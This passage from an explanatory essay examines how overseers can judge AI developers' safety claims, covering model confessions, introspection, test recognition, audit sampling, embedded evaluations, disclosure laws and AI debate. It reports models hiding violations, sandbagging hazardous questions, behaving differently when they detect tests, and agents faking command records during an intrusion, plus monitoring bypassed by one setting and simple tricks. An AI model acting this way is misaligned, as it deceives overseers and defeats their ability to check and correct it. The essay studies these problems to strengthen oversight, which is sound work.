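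OpenAI's headline figure is that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This is a share of all cases, though it is easy to misread as a share of violations. If the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, but if it broke them in a tenth, it failed to confess 44%. To judge how much a lack of confession reveals, an overseer needs to know the share of violations that went unconfessed.

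According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Such errors are better than lying, but an overseer still doesn't learn about the mistake from a confession that reports no problems. Models also seem better at reporting what they did than why. In tests that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, Barak and colleagues found that it often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it was trying to avoid the consequences of a high score. They also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions people think to ask, whereas its reasoning can reveal problems nobody expected.

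The wording of the question can change the answer as well. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a model play a text adventure and then declare how its quest had ended. When it could choose only "complete" or "unreachable", it made one of these claims in 38 of 40 games. When it could also choose "incomplete", it made one of them in 7 of 40. The study tested only one model in one invented game, but an overseer who offers only "complied" and "did not comply" may be causing some of the false reports.

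### Can a model observe its own states?

Even an honest model can report only what it can detect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives four requirements for a real report of an internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that changing the state would change the report. The model can't just infer the state from what it has already written, as an outsider could. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, because a model with a strong impulse to write "love" might write the word without noticing the impulse.

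Researchers test this by inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it notices anything. Bronder summarises the results as sometimes accurate but unreliable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) makes the strongest case that some reports reflect the model's internal state. Its experiments changed a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and identified internal components that affect whether the model reports a change and where it locates it, so the reports can't all be guesses from the text.

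Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. In one earlier experiment, models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, but Singh and colleagues found that classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In another, models had to detect tampering with their internal states, but they couldn't reliably tell it from changes to the input. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models notice something is odd without knowing what. Bronder describes a similar finding by Lederman and Mahowald in open models.

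These positions are compatible, because a report can depend on an internal state and still describe it badly. So a model's statement that something seems wrong may justify an investigation, even if its diagnosis is weak evidence of the cause. Its denial of a hidden goal is even weaker evidence, because an honest model that couldn't detect the goal would write the same denial as a dishonest one.

### When a model can recognise a test

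Overseers who ignore a model's explanations and judge it by its behaviour may still be relying on evidence the model partly controls. A model that can distinguish a test from real use can behave differently in each, even if it has no intentions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

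In their main example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. The company will then use it 10,000 times. Beforehand, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once released. How much a clean record should reassure the company depends on what a misaligned assistant would do:

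| What a misaligned assistant would do | Chance of a clean record | Chance that it is misaligned after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code 1% of the time, in tests and in use | 0.004% | under 1 in 20,000 |
| Act strategically, but without being able to recognise tests | 37% | 27% |
| Act strategically and recognise every test | 100% | 50% |

The middle row is the best the company can hope for from a strategic model. To have a reasonable chance of release, the model must misbehave rarely enough to write only about 10 pieces of insecure code in 10,000 uses, compared with 100 in the first row. In the last row, the tests provide no evidence about how the model will behave after release.

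The company won't know which row applies. If there is even a 10% chance that a misaligned assistant would recognise every test, no number of passed tests can reduce the chance of misalignment below 9%. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real use would help more than adding tests. When only some situations are recognisable, Kovařík and colleagues find that extra tests may help or add nothing, depending on whether tests or real use are easier to spot.

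Current models sometimes recognise tests. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated but doesn't always put this into words. Overseers therefore can't measure this awareness just by searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a test. A few days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that its figures for how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored count only what the model wrote down.

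It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven open-weight models that they were being evaluated. The models then tended to falsify fewer records and use forbidden tools less often, but the effect was weak. Their accuracy on hazardous science questions also tended to fall slightly relative to their accuracy on harmless ones. That could make a model look safer in a test of dangerous capabilities when it may only be underperforming.

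A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test can hide an ability, but it can't complete a task that is beyond it, so a strong result remains informative. Test recognition undermines the evidence from weak results and good behaviour, which are the findings a developer would most like to publish.

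## What does an independent audit add when the developer controls access?

So far the overseer has mostly had to interpret evidence that someone else handed over. It could instead send an auditor to collect evidence directly. How much this adds depends on who decides what the auditor can examine.

### Who picks the records?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. An auditor can't conclude that a safeguard works just by asking staff, or make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind.

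An auditor may single out particular items, such as unusually large payments, but can't project the results onto the rest of the accounts. That requires a representative sample. Suppose a developer has 10,000 logs of AI agents working inside the company. An auditor draws 59 at random and finds no fault in any of them. If 5% of all the logs were faulty, each draw would be clean with probability 0.95, and the chance that all 59 were clean would be about:

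0.95^59 = 0.0485

If the fault rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 logs would be clean less than 5% of the time, so an auditor who finds no faults in 59 logs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1% with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 299 clean logs.

If the developer picks the 59 logs, the auditor learns only that at least 59 clean logs exist. Even if 4,000 of the 10,000 were faulty, the developer would have 6,000 clean ones to choose from. The 5% bound also fails if the developer chose in good faith but took the logs from its most careful team.

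Random sampling can't detect faults in records the auditor never received. If 10% of the logs are missing, 59 randomly drawn logs with no faults show only that fewer than 5% of the logs the auditor did receive are faulty. The overall rate could be as high as 14.5% (the missing 10%, plus 5% of the remaining 90%). The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to test whether the information a company gives them is complete as well as accurate, or to test the company's controls over both. An auditor has to look outside the records to find what is missing from them. For example, later payments may reveal a debt that nobody entered in the ledger. Similarly, an auditor could check the developer's computing bills for signs of unreported AI safety tests.

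METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found incomplete and inaccurate records when they investigated the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transcripts were missing an estimated 10% of the agents' activity. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their commands.

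### Environmental audits in Gujarat

Good sampling is little use if the auditor would rather not find anything. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. Working with the state regulator for two years, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system:

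- Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

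A clean report from such an auditor was almost no evidence that a plant complied with the limit. Of every 100 plants, 41 complied and 93 received a clean report. Even if all 41 compliant plants received one, a clean report raised the chance that a plant complied only from 41% to 44%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If false clean reports in the example fell by that much, from 52 to about 10, a clean report would mean an 80% chance of compliance. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

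Plants were assigned to the reform at random, so the experiment shows that the package as a whole caused these changes. It can't show how much each part contributed, because the reformed plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together. The accuracy bonus came later, but its effect is also hard to isolate because other things may have changed between the first year and the second. The reform didn't work simply by bringing in more honest firms, since firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully at the reformed plants.

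### Who set the terms for AI evaluators?

Outside evaluators usually need a developer's agreement to see anything that isn't public, and two METR reports from 2026 show how much the terms vary. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that they could plausibly do so on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down.

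METR also took part in two embedded assessments, a pilot at Anthropic and the OpenAI investigation. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually in the developer's offices.

| Assessment | Scope | Timing | Model or system examined | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report | Anthropic's own report, plus METR's questions | Anthropic supplied drafts on 11 February and 3 March | Opus 4.6, already released | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it |
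| Report on four companies | METR's questions and tests | One month, with companies free to leave | Each company's most capable internal models, which the company supplied | No veto, but companies could redact their non-public information |
| Pilot at Anthropic | Part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents | Three weeks, after an Anthropic employee proposed it | The live monitoring system | METR included findings in the four-company report, on that report's terms |
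| Investigation at OpenAI | The agents' behaviour in one incident | Six days on site, after the harm | Records of the agents, but not the model itself | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from an agreed description of the terms |

The developer's choice of timing can bias the evidence even when the evaluator is free to report everything. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to invite a review when they expect a good result. Inspectors of food, drugs and nuclear materials deal with this partly by arriving unannounced. Suppose a developer's monitoring fails on 10% of days. The developer could easily schedule a visit for a day when it works, but an evaluator who visited on twelve random days would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one failure. Surprise visits to an AI developer would be harder to arrange, because evaluators may need vetting and company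 laptops before they can start.

Older evaluation reports often left out the terms on which the evaluators worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of an evaluation, from 0 for no description to 2 for a comprehensive one. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid. All seven reports by outside evaluators scored 0 on integrity. These scores measure what the reports disclosed, so a well-run evaluation could still score 0.

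### What did access reveal?

With access, METR found faults that nobody could have found from Anthropic's publications. During the pilot, one METR employee discovered that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity bypass Anthropic's monitoring. The system also missed work that agents had passed to other agents, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered some of the flaws far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

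In the Opus 4.6 review, private information sometimes reassured METR and sometimes worried it. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had checked those environments and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded its concern about the scan from significant to minor.

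Anthropic also disclosed methodological errors in its test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, and said the model was probably less capable of this than reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but more inclined to suspect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

One of METR's best criticisms needed no special access. Anthropic's report cited a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher. METR noticed in the model's system card that five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

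METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. An overseer can take METR's agreement as support for the conclusion, but not as proof that the developer's argument is sound. This matters for the next model because the developer will have to decide whether to release it without evidence from weeks of uneventful public use.

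METR gave the public an independent opinion on the omissions that Anthropic had marked in the public report, but not on the unmarked ones. It saw the five redacted passages and considered all five redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of one passage. Anthropic had also told METR other things privately that appeared nowhere in the report, and METR did not review whether the report should have included them.

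### Vetoes and silent exits

A favourable review can still be strong evidence when the developer had the right to veto it. If an evaluator's verdict is as accurate as the toy test and the developer blocks every unfavourable one, a published review still has the toy test's likelihood ratio of 4.5, because blocking an unfavourable verdict doesn't make it favourable.

The veto mainly affects what the overseer can infer when no review appears. As with a missing test, the lack of a published review is strong evidence of a problem only if the public knows that a review took place. Anthropic let METR disclose throughout that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so outsiders would have noticed a veto. The four-company exercise improved on this by giving no company a veto over the report, but companies could withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then dropped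 out.

This calculation assumes that the veto doesn't affect the evaluator's judgement. If an evaluator who feared a veto gave favourable reviews to 50% of unsafe models, rather than the 20% in the toy test, the ratio for a published review would fall from 4.5 to 1.8.

### How independent are the evaluators?

According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no payment for its evaluations but does use free access and model usage from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A developer therefore can't use a fee to pressure METR, as a Gujarat plant could with its auditor, but it can decline to work with METR again.

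METR acknowledges that this affects its work. It designed the four-company exercise partly to preserve good relations, which is one reason it offered the silent exit. It challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. All of these choices favour the companies. They don't show that METR's conclusions, which it stands by, were wrong, but an overseer should expect the report to be somewhat kinder than one by an evaluator who didn't need to be invited back.

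Some of the dispute is about what evaluators claim to provide. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects more broadly that evaluators make the public prove that a system is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that it is safe. This criticism is fair for any regime that lets a developer proceed whenever evaluators find nothing. But regulators decide who bears the burden of proof, and a regulator that required developers to prove safety would still need someone outside the company to check the proof.

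Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on the result. They also suggest waiting periods before evaluators can join a developer they have assessed. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

Regulators could go further, as in the Gujarat reform, by having developers pay into a common fund, assigning evaluators at random, and having a second evaluator repeat a random part of the work. Few organisations are qualified to evaluate frontier models, so random assignment would be of limited value. Repeating part of the work would still be possible with only two evaluators, provided that each could see the original records.

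### Auditors by 31 December

The White House Accord will soon create more work for AI auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) less respectfully sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

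In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

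Each company will hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did. The deadlines don't cover what the auditors may examine, how they will select it or whether they can publish their findings. The minimum standards are due a month after the auditors are, so the auditors may at first have no agreed standards to audit against.

An overseer would therefore learn very little from the news that all six companies had met the December deadline, since a careless company can sign a contract as easily as a careful one. The overseer would learn more from the terms of the contract. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get the same access as the developer's own risk assessors, and that the developer explain any refusal of further access. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months, with narrow rights to redact. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised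 to host embedded assessments, and Anthropic's has promised ongoing access. If either company's auditor gets much less access than this, the overseer should ask why.

### Do developers act on the findings?

An audit can also reduce risk directly if the developer fixes what the auditor finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence of this in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the reports' 1,120 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the developer had publicly linked to the finding.

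Developers may have fixed some of the 86% of findings that had no publicly credited fix, because the study would miss any fix that a developer didn't announce or announced without crediting the evaluator. The true share of findings fixed would be 14% if developers publicly credited every fix, but about 56% if they credited only one in four.

Because this study and *Audit Cards* both relied on published documents, no developer could limit their scope or block their release. But neither could include a finding that a developer had chosen not to publish.

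Without a follow-up check, the overseer can't tell whether a developer has fixed a fault without announcing it or hasn't fixed it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt and report on their progress. An evaluator with continuing access could then test whether each repair works. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious faults from METR's pilot, but METR's public report doesn't describe any formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to act.

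### Checking what cannot be published

Some evidence has to stay secret, for example because it would help an attacker. In confidential verification, the developer shows this evidence to a body the overseer trusts, which publishes only its conclusion. METR's opinion on Anthropic's redactions is a modest example.

An independent audit can give the public assurance without revealing any records. If a verifier draws 299 agent logs at random from a complete set and announces that none showed a serious fault, the public can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the logs in the set contain one. The announcement has to state how many logs the verifier checked and who chose them. If it states only that the verifier "reviewed the logs and found no serious faults", the public can't calculate any bound.

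The verifier also has to keep developers' information confidential, or they won't cooperate. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But secrecy makes the verifier's work harder to check, since outsiders can't repeat it. A second verifier could repeat part of the work in confidence, like the back-checks in Gujarat.

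In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders couldn't check the claims. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, then provided some independent support. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

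Confidential verification suits a claim that a weakness exists, because one working method proves it even though the companies chose what to show. The British agency also saw no immediate threat to the public, and The Jerusalem Post quotes a similar assessment by the US government. These assessments are harder to verify because they depend partly on whether anyone else has found the same weaknesses.

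Most safety claims are about the absence of something, such as serious incidents or dangerous abilities. If the companies had claimed to have found no other weaknesses, the British agency could not have confirmed that from a briefing. It would have needed to search their research records, or at least draw its own sample from them.

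## Which disclosure rules make silence informative, and which backfire?

A developer can limit an audit by controlling access and leave out a test by controlling publication. The law can take away some of this control. Unraveling, in which developers disclose results because readers treat silence as bad news, breaks down when outsiders don't know whether the developer has a result, when publishing is burdensome, or when readers aren't sceptical enough of silence. A disclosure rule helps when it fixes one of these problems.

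### What four kinds of rule supply

When developers must run a fixed list of tests, outsiders know that results exist. In the Dye model, this raises q, the chance that the developer has a result, to nearly 1, so silence becomes nearly the worst possible news. Required testing also prevents the problem that Matthews and Postlewaite identified, where a seller who must disclose any result chooses not to test. But a fixed list becomes less informative as models saturate its tests, and a developer can still run a required test with little effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

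Advance registration lets the developer choose its tests but shows outsiders which ones it chose, as medical registries do. A developer can get around this by piloting tests privately. Suppose ten tests exist for some risk, and a developer secretly tries all ten and registers only those its model passes. At the toy test's pass rates, a safe model would typically have nine registered passes and an unsafe one two, with no registered failures for either. An overseer could tell them apart only by knowing that there were ten tests to choose from. Registration therefore works best alongside a fixed list of tests, or with checks of computing records for unregistered runs.

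Penalties for omitting material results can offset what a developer loses by publishing them. If publishing a bad result would cost a developer $50 million in sales, and the developer sees a 20% chance that anyone would discover the omission, the fine has to exceed $250 million before publishing is cheaper. Strong enough penalties can make silence good news, as in Marinovic and Varas's model. Marinovic and Varas also consider a whistleblower who can investigate at some expense and earns a reward for proving concealment. If firms never hid anything, the whistleblower would stop looking, and firms could then hide things safely. Some concealment therefore survives however large the penalty, so silence is never completely reliable.

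The fourth option is a second informed party whose interests oppose the developer's. It can publish what the developer holds back, so the overseer no longer needs to be sceptical.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) was the first US state law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The table covers the duties of large developers.

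| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | A safety framework and transparency reports | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk |
| What the regulator gets | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | The full framework, a report on each model, and incident reports |
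| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three contains a fixed list of tests. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so it can omit a test by leaving it out of the framework. The EU Code comes closest, because it lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But those samples go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see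 only a summary.

A developer can also avoid public reporting on a model it uses only internally. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others. For internal use, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. An early version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but according to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed that requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

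They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 53 now covers incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion. Before July, the absence of a report under SB 53 was no reason for an overseer to feel reassured, because the law didn't require one.

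SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover half-truths. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it doesn't apply to a developer that keeps quiet. Redactions are easier to spot than omissions, because the developer must describe and justify each one as far as secrecy permits. It must also keep the original text for five years.

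The RAISE Act has similar gaps. The law firm Davis Polk says the amendments bring the Act closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections. But a new state office can write further rules, so New York could add required tests without passing another law.

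California's rules may also tighten. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the intrusion. In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one creates a public registry of auditors by 2029. The registry will not list evaluations.

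### What a subpoena added

SB 53 also makes a developer liable for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into something like a required test. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released Astra without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

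California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew about.

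The state got this number by asking a question that OpenAI had to answer, but it learned less about the incidents themselves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI refused to describe the full set of incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that every major lab faces the same problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. Until the details come out, an overseer can't tell whether the undisclosed incidents were trivial or the most serious of all.

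### When rivals bring out the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between informed parties can replace a reader's scepticism. In the safety test with scores from 1 to 4, suppose the overseer naively assumes every undisclosed score is 2.5. A developer alone would publish a 3 or a 4 and hide a 1 or a 2. But if a critic also knows the score, can prove it, and wants the overseer to think badly of the model, the critic will publish every 1 and 2. The overseer then learns the score each time without drawing any inference from silence.

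The general condition for silence to be informative is that whenever the overseer is about to make a wrong decision, at least one party who can prove the facts would prefer the right one. Having many parties doesn't guarantee this. Two developers may be willing to expose flaws in each other's safeguards, but neither gains from publishing evidence of a flaw they share if stricter rules would hurt both.

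A critic will also usually know less than the developer. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study a challenger who has evidence only some of the time. Their set-up extends the Dye model neatly. The developer still knows the model's safety with probability q, and the critic now knows it independently with probability r. After silence the estimate is again t, and the developer hides anything below t while the critic hides anything above it. The estimate is correct when:

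(1 − r)t² = (1 − q)(1 − t)²

| Chance that the critic knows (r), with q = 90% | Estimate after silence (t) | How often both are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.31 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 10% |

Silence becomes rarer and less alarming as the critic becomes better informed. Once both sides are equally well informed, the critic learns nothing from silence.

The balance between developer and critic can also change what the developer builds. In an example by Ben-Porath and colleagues, one project is certain to be worth 4, while another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, an average of 3. Outsiders can't see which project the developer chose, and the developer has a 50% chance of learning the outcome early. If outsiders expect the safe project, they value silence at 4. The developer can then secretly gamble, publish a 6 and hide a 0, for an average valuation of 4.5. Outsiders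 anticipate this, so in equilibrium the developer gambles and gets an average of only 3. If only the critic can disclose, the developer becomes too cautious. If both are equally well informed, the developer chooses the better project.

Employees are the critics most likely to know as much as the developer, although their interests only partly conflict with the developer's. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, but it offers them no reward, and legislators dropped contractors from the bill. Marinovic and Varas note that under the US False Claims Act, a whistleblower can receive 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. In their example, four GlaxoSmithKline employees revealed that the company had concealed two studies of a diabetes drug's heart risks, and the company agreed to pay $3 billion.

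### Debate between AI models

Researchers have tried to create opposed parties by having two AI models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine, so part of each argument was verifiable, as Milgrom and Roberts require.

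Later results are more mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged contested claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after hearing one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player in chess would score about 91%, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of the other three games. Even 52% is far too low to rely on for a dangerous system.

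Debate also can't produce a fact that neither model has. Two copies of one model may share a blind spot or an incentive to hide something, in which case they are opponents only in their assigned roles. If no one can check a quotation or a calculation, the judge must again weigh unverifiable claims.

### How disclosure rules can backfire

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework but not for making a modest one, so a vague framework is the safest legally. The law limits this by requiring each framework to address ten topics. A developer must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which should make it harder to make silent revisions of the kind Zhu found.

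Punishing bad results also discourages testing, as long as an untested model can go ahead. A regulator can avoid this by treating a missing test at least as severely as a failed one. A $1 million fine for skipping the test is too small if failing would cost $100 million.

A truthful warning can also make a competitor hurry. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, because more advanced models produce such findings more often. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This example shows that a laboratory can respond quickly to news of progress, but it doesn't show that a safety warning has ever had this effect.

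In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories that find a hazard are advanced, and a rival gains from speeding up if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Advanced laboratories warn less often because they have more to lose from a race, so the rival takes a voluntary warning as a sign that the laboratory is less likely to be advanced. Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and each decision to speed up raises it by 4. The last two rows of the table extend the example to compulsory reporting, assuming that the laboratory would test anyway.

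| Reporting rule | Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no reward | 11% | −0.02 |
| Voluntary, best reward | 38% | −0.04 |
| Voluntary, large reward | 100% | +0.08 |
| Voluntary, with a reward and a confidential option | 8% | −0.16 |
| Compulsory and public | 100% | +0.20 |
| Compulsory and confidential | no public warning | −0.40 |

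A small reward for warnings helps, but too large a reward does more harm than good. Compulsory publication is the worst rule in this example because it removes the rival's reason to discount a warning. The figures are illustrative, and the ranking would change if warnings protected people more than races endangered them. Still, the example supports SB 53's confidential channel for a reason other than sparing developers embarrassment. With that channel, however, the public learns nothing from silence and must trust the regulator to act.

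Critics can discourage disclosure even without any law. A detailed system card gives them more to attack than a thin one, and a developer that publishes nothing may escape attention. If weak cards attract more hostility than missing ones, the most open developers will learn to publish less. When one developer admits a mistake, critics can reduce this effect by asking its competitors whether they have made the same one, and by treating a refusal to answer as worse than the admission.

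Developers will probably face more pressure to mislead. As models become more dangerous, a developer that wants to appear safe will have more to hide, and governments will be more willing to stop it if it tells the truth. It may also want to keep its staff from objecting or foreign governments from becoming alarmed. Cards could get worse even if developers have no wish to mislead, either because they let AI write the cards before it can do so well, or because faster releases leave outsiders less time to check them.

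Other factors favour more reliable disclosure. AI can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than a human team can, developers may put more work into cards as more depends on them, and outsiders will have stronger reasons to look for errors. It is hard to know whether these factors will outweigh the opposing ones, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a developer that has been candid will stay candid when it has more to lose by it.

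Even a poor system card is usually better than none, because it commits the developer to statements that outsiders can check, and its gaps show them what to ask about. But a selective card can leave a reader who takes it at face value further from the truth than no card would.

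## How should an overseer update on an actual safety report?

Whatever the law requires, an overseer eventually has a particular report to judge. Medical reviewers have a similar task when they combine published trials and suspect that some results are missing. Page, Sterne and colleagues, in *ROB-ME*, give them a structured way to do it. An overseer can borrow its first steps and add the arithmetic of likelihood ratios:

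1. Before opening the report, write down the safety claim and the tests that should bear on it.
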